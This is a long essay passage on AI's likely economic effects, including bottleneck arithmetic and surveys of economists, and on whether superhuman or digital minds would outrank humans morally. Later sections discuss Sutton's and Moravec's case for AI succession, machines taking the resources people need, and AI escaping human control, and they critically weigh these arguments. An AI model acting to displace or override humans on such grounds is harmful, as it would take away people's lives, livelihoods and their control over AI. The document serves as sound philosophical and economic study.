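Similar arithmetic applies to whole economies. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece by an Oxford researcher, puts manufacturing and professions such as law and banking at roughly 20% of the US and British economies. If AI doubled productivity there and did nothing elsewhere, total output would rise by only 20%. Even that assumes customers want twice as much of what these sectors produce. If customers wanted everything in the same proportions as before, and workers moved to where they were needed, output would rise by about 11%, since 1 / (0.8 + 0.2 / 2) ≈ 1.11.

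But spread over ten years, a 20% gain would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the present US rate of about 2%. The estimate also assumes that AI will do little for construction, hospitality and care, which would no longer hold if robots became good at physical work.

Economists describe the problem by asking whether tasks are substitutes or complements. Two tasks are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is more useful when there is more of the other. A common formula for the output of two equally important tasks, done in amounts x_1 and x_2, is

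Y = (½ × x_1^ρ + ½ × x_2^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

This is the same generalized mean that Fourati applied to test scores. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace the other. The table shows how output changes if AI greatly increases the amount of the first task while people do the second as before.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times as much of the first task | Output with 1,000 times as much |
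|---|---|---|
| 0 (each is useless without the other) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500 |

When two tasks are complements and machines can do only one of them, the other soon limits output, however cheap the automated task becomes. People who can do the other task then become more valuable, and spending shifts towards work that machines can't do. Economists call the rising relative cost of such work Baumol's cost disease.

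Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ partly because they assume different amounts of automation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Daron Acemoglu estimated that realistic near-term adoption would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points. Both estimates date from 2024, and Aghion and Bunel's starts from the tasks GPT-4 could do with additional software. They are therefore poor guides to the effects of late-2026 AI, let alone of a system that met the definition of HLMI.

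### Programming as a test case

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI is especially strong at it and few regulations delay its use. Two studies from 2026 measured different stages of programming work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, is a study of 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

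The bottleneck formula can reproduce the gap between 180% and 30%. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30%, coding would have been about 36% of the work of producing a release, and making it instantaneous would raise releases by only 56%. This estimate is rough because 180% was the largest effect found and more coding activity can just mean smaller, more frequent changes. The doubling at He and colleagues' firm has a similar weakness, because developers told to double their pull requests can split one change into two. Still, both results fit the idea that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing code to deciding what to build, checking it and getting people to use it.

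*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter in June 2026, draws a stronger conclusion. It divides software development into deciding, executing and delivering, and argues that AI compresses only the executing. It also disputes reports of mass layoffs caused by AI. In February the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs and cited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap laid off about 1,000 people after an activist investor had demanded savings. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs, its chief executive said that AI had nothing to do with it.

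The essay claims there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it passes some level of capability. But the evidence shows only that AI had not replaced software engineers by mid-2026, and AI may not have reached that level by then. If a later system could also decide what to build and take responsibility for delivering it, those tasks would no longer protect anyone's job.

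Elsewhere in the labor market, the early signs are mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a US study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it was unrelated to whether employers had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable.

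### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

If diffusion is slow, even very capable AI should have modest effects at first. Karger and colleagues tested whether experts believe this by asking about AI's capabilities and its economic effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

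Participants read descriptions of three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle nearly all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that AI in this scenario could run a business as well as a competent chief executive. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not anyone was using it yet.

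On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance of best matching AI in 2030, the moderate scenario 47% and the slow one 39%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%. Participants also forecast the economy of 2050, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario had come true.

| Group | Annual growth around 2050, overall | Annual growth, rapid scenario | Labor force participation in 2050, overall | Labor force participation, rapid scenario |
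|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62% in February 2026 and would fall even without much AI, mainly because the population is aging. Economists expected 59.2% in the slow scenario and a further drop of 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 10 million people, in the rapid one. They also expected the richest 10% of households to own 80% of the country's wealth in the rapid scenario, up from 71% in 2023. All of these figures have precedents in American history. For example, economic growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973, and the richest 10% last owned 80% of wealth in 1939.

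If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects the US economy to grow at a rate Americans have seen before. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy in 2050 would be about 25% larger in this rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast. Under the bottleneck formula, AI could produce a gain of that size by making a fifth of all work instantaneous. If AI can do most work, bottlenecks alone can't explain so small a gain, so the economists must also expect that many employers won't use AI for work it can do.

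Even in the rapid scenario, the forecasters expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. They most often explained their growth forecasts by citing slow and uneven diffusion, which they compared to the spread of electrification, cars and personal computers. They also cited aging populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. In the rapid scenario, they expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% to 57% of the labor force by 2050, as Baumol's cost disease would suggest.

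The medians deserve some caution. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but the final sample includes only 121, just two of them from the group of especially well-known economists. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards past growth rates. The economists were also very unsure, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth around 2050 in the rapid scenario. Their pooled answers implied about a 14% chance that labor force participation would fall below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

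### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the economists' forecasts (a measure of their spread) into four parts. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios and compared them with the rapid scenario. The results for growth up to 2030 are below.

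| Source of variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The last two rows add up to about 5%, the share of the variance that comes from not knowing how capable AI will be. Most of that 5% is individual uncertainty. Disagreement between economists makes up 16.4% of the total, and almost all of it concerns what AI will do to the economy at a given level of capability. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong, at least about these economists.

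Uncertainty about AI capability accounts for little of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts because they expect even rapid progress to have little effect on growth by 2030. If the rapid scenario has a 14% chance and would raise growth by one percentage point, not knowing whether it will happen contributes 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or about 0.12, to the variance. That is roughly 5% of the total, which is about 2.2. If the economists had expected rapid progress to raise growth by ten points, the same uncertainty would have contributed 12, or about 85% of a much larger total. Because the small share follows from their belief that rapid progress wouldn't change growth much, it can't be evidence for that belief.

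Combining two scenarios also hides some disagreement about capability. If one economist expected slow progress and another moderate progress, the method would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. This probably matters little, because the median forecasts for those two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that people may have imagined different abilities under the same label.

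LEAP asked its panelists to rate AI's importance on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the spring of 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers.

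Narayanan and Kapoor could accept level 8, since electricity is one of their examples of a normal technology. But the experts also gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 within 14 years, which would make it at least as important as agriculture. Among panelists who answered both times, the average rating had risen since the summer of 2025, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The scale measures importance, not growth, so these answers don't strictly contradict the economists' 3.5%, but they suggest that many experts take seriously the possibility of a break with the past century.

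### When machines can do the remaining tasks too

The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI can learn the bottleneck tasks too. In past waves of automation, workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do, and those tasks limited how fast output could grow. A machine as adaptable as a person could do those tasks as well. The lawyer's remaining hour with each client limits her output only as long as clients need a human for it.

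A second reply is that companies could adopt advanced AI quickly. Electric power was slow to transform factories partly because people had to rebuild the factories around it. An AI system that could read email, join meetings and learn a company's procedures would fit into an existing workplace much as a new employee does. Entrepreneurs could also start companies staffed mostly by AI and take customers from firms that were slow to change. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly.

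Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely skeptical that AI agents can be "drop-in replacements" for workers, because companies would still need to test them carefully and fit them into existing work. According to a commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. This test is useful because, unlike benchmark scores, it measures how much adaptation a product needs.

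The most dramatic reply comes from economic models in which machines can replace labor completely. In an ordinary economy, investment can produce more equipment but not more workers, so each additional machine eventually adds less output. If machines can do all the work, that limit disappears. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000 to build and produces $50,000 of output a year, and a tenth of the machines wear out annually. If owners reinvest 40% of the output, they can build one new machine each year for every five they have, and the number of machines grows by 20% − 10% = 10% a year. If research then halves the cost of building a machine, growth rises to 40% − 10% = 30%.

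When machines also do the research, their growing numbers can keep lowering the cost, and growth accelerates, much as in an intelligence explosion. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models with this result. They also report that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly substitute for human labor. Erdil and Besiroglu are very uncertain because regulation, physical limits or problems with aligning AI could prevent it. In a model by Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI, but wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

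These models are right about what would follow if nothing else were scarce. But the machines would need land, energy and minerals, and any one of these could become the new bottleneck. People might also continue to insist on human judges or nurses. The size of that remaining human share matters a great deal, because a limit remains in the formula unless machines can do all work, even if they can do 99% of it. The economists' rapid scenario covered most tasks rather than all, so the gap between their forecast of 3.5% growth and a model with 30% growth partly reflects different assumptions about how much work machines can do.

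### Common ground, and why exact parity may not matter

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the *AI 2027* team and the two defenders of "normal technology". They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans can do faster and more cheaply. Before then, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably switch to others. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all".

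Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* team mainly about how strong AGI could be built. The *AI 2027* team thinks an AI company will more likely than not build it within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't be built in a laboratory, because a system would need a lot of real-world experience to do real work reliably, and that experience accumulates slowly. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

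The two sides also made some shared predictions, and a few can already be checked against events in 2026. They thought AI might match the best humans on existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028, and Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which looks much too cautious given AI's solutions to open mathematical problems in 2026. They also expected people to still be doing most jobs in early 2029, and that has held so far. Capability has thus advanced faster than both sides expected, but it has not yet caused the economic upheaval that *AI 2027* predicts.

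Slow early effects don't show that later ones will be slow too. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's effects could arrive gradually even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparisons are good evidence about tools that people had to learn to use, but much weaker evidence about a machine that could learn to do the adapting itself, because no earlier technology could do that.

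Neither side thinks much depends on the moment AI exactly equals humans. According to AI Snake Oil's essay, AI's uneven abilities will transform the economy long before it is humanlike in every respect. The *AI 2027* team thinks AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, once it matches top humans at most jobs but not all.

An employer's decision to use a machine depends on its cost as well as how well it performs compared with a person. A bookkeeping system that makes slightly more mistakes than a person may still be worth using if it costs a fiftieth as much, while a surgical robot that outperforms surgeons may go unused if it costs more than they do. A machine can also replace workers without matching all their skills. Travelers now book flights on airlines' websites instead of calling a travel agent, though no airline's website ever became as good as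 an agent at planning a whole trip.

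## Whether passing human level matters morally in itself

When airline websites took over much of the work of travel agents, nobody suggested that the websites deserved moral consideration. People might feel differently about a machine that could argue, make plans and object to being switched off. Some philosophers hold that abilities like these give a being rights, whatever it is made of, and a few think that a mind far more capable than ours would have stronger rights than we do. Machines without rights could still raise moral problems. It might be wrong to build something that could take humanity's place, and people who had come to no harm might find their lives emptier once machines did everything better.

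### Would a better mind have a higher moral status?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan distinguishes moral standing from moral status in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). A being has standing if it counts morally in its own right, while status is comparative. A cat and a child both have standing, but most people think the child has the higher status and would rescue her first from a burning building.

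Buchanan argues that the highest moral status belongs to persons, meaning beings that can reason about what to do, answer for their actions and hold others to account. He treats personhood as a threshold, so a being that has passed it gains no further status by reasoning better, which explains why a brilliant judge has no more human rights than a mediocre one.

If Buchanan is right, a being's moral status changes at a certain level of ability, which nearly all adult humans have reached. But none of the usual definitions of human-level AI describes that level. A machine could do every office job better than a top professional without being able to take responsibility for a promise, while another might understand promises and blame but be bad at bookkeeping. On his view, a machine that reached the threshold would be our moral equal, even if it were much more intelligent than us.

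Nicholas Agar (2012) disagrees, arguing in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that there could be "post-persons" whose moral status is higher than ours. He was writing about humans with biological or electronic enhancements, but his argument concerns mental capacities and would apply to a machine that had them. He uses Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong thresholds, above which no improvement makes any difference, and weak ones, above which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students with somewhat different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class and sends the much better ones to the advanced class. Equal moral status among humans is compatible with either kind of threshold, because the differences between people might all be moderate.

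Agar argues that post-persons could have more protection against being killed than persons have, because protection comes in degrees. This might seem impossible if killing an innocent person is always wrong, but Agar cites Jeff McMahan's point that most people allow exceptions. They would accept the deaths of a few power-plant workers if nothing else could stop a reactor from destroying a town. If killing one person could be justified to save 10,000 others, say, killing one post-person might be justified only to save a million.

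Buchanan's most serious doubt is that nobody can describe what would put a being above persons in moral status. A machine that did harder calculations or remembered more would just be a cleverer person. Agar replies that we should expect this, because anyone who fully understood the higher form of reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already be a post-person. This seems too strong, since people without perfect pitch can say what it is and test whether someone else has it.

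Agar's positive argument is inductive. Rocks have no moral claims, sheep have some and persons have more. Since the ability to reason could improve far beyond the human range, he thinks it unlikely that persons have the highest possible moral status. He considers this better evidence than we have for life on other planets, because we know of only one planet with life but three levels of moral status. But each of those levels differs from the one below it by a new kind of ability. Sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and persons can also reason about right and wrong. Post-persons would have more of an ability that persons already have, so the pattern supports a fourth status only if enough improvement in reasoning eventually produces a new kind of ability. Agar would leave that question to sincere beings with better minds, much as weak mathematics students defer to strong ones. We can only guess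 their answer until they exist, and they would have a personal stake in it because it would affect their own privileges.

### Agar's case against creating our superiors

Agar thinks post-persons are possible and that creating them would be wrong, because their needs would rightly come before ours. He assumes they would treat humans exactly as morality requires, so his argument doesn't depend on AI escaping human control.

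People already allow a few persons to be sacrificed to save a great many in what Agar calls supreme emergencies, but not merely to gain a benefit. Doctors therefore may not perform lethal experiments on patients, however useful the results. But people do allow lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Agar expects post-persons to be entitled to use us in the same way, and thinks our similarity to enhanced humans might make us ideal subjects. We probably wouldn't get much in return, just as monkeys with Parkinson's disease aren't treated ahead of human patients.

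Humans would then have no complaint against the post-persons. They would be like people who lose their farmland to climate change and receive a fair share of the remaining food, and whose complaint is against those who caused the shortage. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that we should avoid having to meet their needs by not creating them.

Whether it would still be wrong to experiment on people after post-persons arrived depends on why it is wrong now. If it is wrong because people can reason and answer for what they do, it would still be wrong, since they would keep those abilities. If it is wrong because nothing ranks above people, they would lose that protection. Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits how we treat everything below us. We feed carrots to rabbits, for example, and test drugs on monkeys. This is weak support if our treatment of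 animals is wrong, as many philosophers believe. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan fails to answer the worry that people would lose this protection, and outlines an alternative answer.

### Intelligence and the ability to suffer

Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) argued against how we treat animals, bases moral concern on the capacity to suffer rather than the ability to reason. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and equal suffering counts equally whoever feels it. Intelligence matters only indirectly, for example because a being that makes plans for its future may lose more by dying. On this view, we would have obligations to a simple machine that felt pain but none to a machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis and felt nothing.

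In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom use two principles that Bostrom had earlier proposed with Yudkowsky. According to the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, the same is true of two beings that differ only in how they came into existence, such as whether they were born or built in a factory. An exact digital copy of a person's mind would therefore have the same moral status as that person if it were conscious.

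These principles rule out prejudice against minds that run on chips, but we can't use them to tell whether a given machine is conscious. Nor can we use them to decide how to treat a conscious machine whose mind works very differently from ours, which is the more likely case. Some philosophers would also give moral status to a machine that pursued goals of its own even if it felt nothing.

Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether human-sized minds are special. Suppose the cost of running a mind is proportional to its size s, and its capacity for welfare grows as s^a. A fixed budget then produces total welfare proportional to s^(a − 1). If a is 0.5, minds a hundredth of human size produce ten times as much welfare for the money as human-sized ones, and if a is 1.5, so do minds a hundred times human size. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship changed at exactly that size, which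 Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence. They allow that it might be less suspicious on theories that define well-being in terms of human nature.

They add that much of the human brain contributes little or nothing to moral status. A large part of the cortex processes detailed images, yet a blind person is as aware as someone with perfect eyesight and matters just as much. Tests of human-level AI reward visual skill, so a machine could move much closer to human level on them without any change in its moral status.

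### A machine that benefits 100 times as much

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways in which a machine's moral claims might exceed ours. A "super-patient" has a higher moral status than humans, as Agar's post-persons do. A "super-beneficiary" gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources, though its moral status could be the same as a human's. The second idea goes back to Robert Nozick's 1974 "utility monster", which gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require them.

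Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources to divide between a human, who gains 1 unit of welfare from each, and a machine, which gains 100.

| Rule | Resources to the human | Resources to the machine | Human's welfare | Machine's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Some priority to the worse off | 9.9 | 990.1 | 9.9 | 99,010 | 99,020 |
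| Equal resources | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50,000 | 50,500 |
| Equal welfare | 990.1 | 9.9 | 990.1 | 990.1 | 1,980 |

A utilitarian maximizing total welfare has to give the machine everything, because each unit of resources the human keeps lowers total welfare by 99 units. The second rule adds the square roots of the two welfare levels, so gains count for less the better off someone already is. It leaves the human about 1% of the resources. Equal welfare leaves the human almost all of the resources but gives up 98% of the possible total welfare.

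A ratio of 100 is not especially high. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than we do, fitting more experience into each day, and they might feel pleasures more intense than any of ours. Evolution made burning agonizing because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing. No meal or sexual encounter matters as much per second, so our pleasures are less intense than our worst pains. Engineers could build minds without that imbalance. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, they could produce it with even fewer resources, by building a mind whose only desire is for a certain red button to be pressed once.

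Copying makes the human's position worse. Under the square-root rule, a human who shares the 1,000 units with n such machines gets 1,000 / (1 + 100n), which is 9.9 units with one machine and 0.00001 with a million. One way to prevent this is to give priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. If all the machines count as one group, the human keeps 9.9 units however many copies anyone makes. But this approach needs a reason for making humans and machines the groups, because the protection disappears if each individual counts as a group.

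*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the claims of a single digital mind with the combined claims of many. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that uses resources better than a human, but their first example is that digital minds could reproduce quickly, which only shows that many of them together could outweigh us. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks that numbers can't override a person's rights, but it matters less to a government with a fixed budget. A basic income of $1,000 a month for 300 million people would fall to about $10 if companies created 30 billion digital citizens with an equal claim to it, and those citizens could also outvote everyone else.

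Buchanan's threshold therefore gives humans less protection than it seems to. It would prevent machines from outranking us, but billions of equals could still leave us with very little. The machines would only need to be conscious, equal to us in status and easy to copy, without being superhuman at anything.

Governments could limit the copying of AIs. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. We would surely restrict human reproduction in that case too, so similar limits on machines need not be discriminatory. They also suggest that a person who copied himself might have to share his one vote with the copies.

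For the longer term, Shulman and Bostrom favor giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving them everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, but only because digital minds would have made the world vastly richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% would be 100 times what humanity has today. Without that growth, the same split would starve us. Someone would also have to enforce the split against a majority that could think faster than we can. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing digital minds to support the arrangement, but they also ask whether it is acceptable to engineer a mind so that it will consent, since most people would object to altering a child's genes for that purpose.

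### Handing the world over to machines

Some people would welcome machines as humanity's successors. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our offspring, who would eventually become independent while humanity faded into the background. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that this succession is inevitable and that we should prepare for it instead of resisting it.

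The comparison with children has some merit. Every generation gives way to another whose values it didn't choose, and few parents think their children wrong them by becoming more capable. But children don't usually take their parents' homes while their parents still live in them. A gradual decline in which people chose to have fewer children, and were glad that machines would carry on their work, would be very different from one in which machines took the land and energy that living people needed. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't help to justify it, just as the inevitability of death doesn't justify murder.

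Many ethical theories value the creation of good new lives. On such theories, Shulman and Bostrom write, failing to fill the future with super-beneficiaries could be an enormous loss. Someone who follows the philosopher Jan Narveson would answer that morality is about making people happy and doesn't require us to create more happy people. If we have duties only to people who already exist, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and creating them would be wrong if it harmed us. But a strict version of this view would also mean that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible to give existing people extra weight but not absolute priority. Even then, a duty to create machines would have to be weighed against the claims of the people they might displace.

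Opponents of succession often object on grounds of consent. A company that builds machines able to displace humanity puts everyone at risk, including people who have never used its products and will get no share of the profits. A surgeon may not perform a dangerous operation on an unwilling patient just because the expected benefits are large. Similarly, they argue, a few engineers may not risk other people's lives or decide for them that machines should replace humanity.

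Consent from eight billion people is impossible, and societies don't demand it for cars or power stations, which also kill people who never agreed to them. Refusing to build AI could also lead to deaths, if the AI would have found cures. So the objection can't require everyone to agree. It is more convincing as a demand for public authorization, with conditions that get stricter as the possible harm gets larger and harder to reverse. Some proposals to prohibit superintelligence would lift the ban only with strong public support.

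Such a demand depends on how much power a system could have over people who haven't agreed to it, not on whether the system has reached human level. A system that was below human level in most respects but could design a lethal virus would need authorization, while a superhuman chess program wouldn't. Even authorization may not justify every outcome, since a majority vote wouldn't make it right to kill the minority.

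### Is it speciesist to side with humans?

Elon Musk has said that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist for wanting to protect humanity from digital minds. Speciesism is prejudice in favor of one's own species. Singer popularized the word to compare our treatment of animals with racism and sexism. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favoring humans over digital minds with equal or stronger moral claims would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

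Singer's argument doesn't support a charge of speciesism over how we treat machines that feel nothing, because they have no suffering to discount. The charge is much more serious for a conscious digital copy of a human mind. Someone who would torture the copy but not the original, only because the copy runs on chips, is making the mistake that "speciesism" describes.

The difficult case is a conscious machine that would benefit more than we would from our homes and food. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own kind. He argued that if superior aliens came to rule us for good reasons, we could still ask which side a human who agreed with them was on. Governments act on a similar loyalty when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom note that an appeal to community might not favor humans for long. If AI systems become our advisers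 and coworkers, we could have closer ties to them than to distant strangers.

We don't need loyalty to our species to object to replacement, though. If a company planned to replace the present population with genetically improved humans who would be cleverer and happier, most people would object just as strongly, even though the newcomers would be human. The objection is that nobody may take away people's lives and livelihoods for the sake of someone who would make better use of them. It would apply equally to replacing conscious machines with a later and better model.

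The charge of speciesism can also count against those who favor succession. If they say that machines deserve to inherit the world because they are more intelligent, they are ranking beings by intelligence, which is how people have long justified what they do to animals. Singer replied that a being's intelligence doesn't determine how much its suffering matters. By the same reasoning, human suffering would matter just as much if machines were more intelligent than we are.

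### What people lose when machines do it better

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a world where everyone is rich and machines do not aim to replace us. People who no longer had paid work could still spend their time on hobbies, exercise and their families. But if a pill kept everyone fit and robots brought up children better than parents could, these activities would lose much of their practical point too.

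Bostrom thinks a good deal could remain. People could still have pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves goals that count only if they reach them by their own efforts, as people do when they climb a mountain that has a cable car. Other people can also give them purposes. If a woman has promised to play the piano at her father's birthday party, a robot can't keep that promise for her, even if it plays better.

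Most people already live with being surpassed. Nearly every amateur pianist knows of thousands of better ones and plays anyway. Being surpassed by AI would be a greater loss for people who are among the best in the world at something, and for anyone who needs to feel useful. Until HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, those whose work a machine takes over can look for something else that others need from them. Afterward, the only work left would be work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. If there is a moral change at human level, this loss of useful work is the best candidate for it, though it would spread over years as machines took over one task after another.

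The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) holds that people would not be worth less if AI surpassed them. It warns that comparing human intelligence too closely with AI encourages us to value people for the work they can do. In Catholic teaching, a person's dignity comes from being created in the image of God and remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious patient or an old person who is suffering. Test results therefore could not take this dignity away from a human or give it to a machine.

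People without religious beliefs can accept much of this, since few of them think that a patient in a coma is worth less than a healthy person. But the argument is only about worth, and a person can keep all her dignity and still have nothing useful to do. The document separately claims that AI can't think and can't match what people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. The argument about dignity doesn't depend on that claim, so it would still hold if machines turned out to think.

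Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject with an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. The date suggests a comparison between AI and the nineteenth-century upheaval of work.

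### The Fields medalists and the purpose of mathematics

Mathematicians have had to face being surpassed by AI sooner than most people. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours (*Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, The Straits Times, 2026). Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published a declaration on the blog of one of them, Terence Tao, under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). More than 7,200 people signed it within five days.

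The medalists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because nobody could solve one without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI system can deliver the proof without anyone going through that process, and if proofs arrive faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians could end up with thousands of true statements and understand few of them. Professors also give students problems to develop their skills, which doesn't work if a machine supplies the answers. The medalists also complain that companies rush to announce results without properly crediting earlier work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an approach to Navier–Stokes that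 he had spent months developing with a colleague, but OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics is in crisis but not that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others value solving problems because it helps them understand. He didn't want to tell the problem-solvers, a large part of the profession that includes him, that their attitude was wrong. Their loss is harder to repair. Companies could publish clearer proofs and give proper credit, which would help people who want to understand, but it wouldn't give anyone back the chance to solve a problem first. Gowers has had a similar loss. His research group in Cambridge hoped to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how humans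 do it, and language models can now prove such theorems without that help.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two sharper criticisms. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, writes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and that some human proofs are too long for anyone to absorb. He compares solving famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a celebrated challenge and is now done by GPS receivers. The comparison works for people who only need the answer, as a navigator does, but mathematicians often want to know why a theorem is true, and a verified proof may not explain that.

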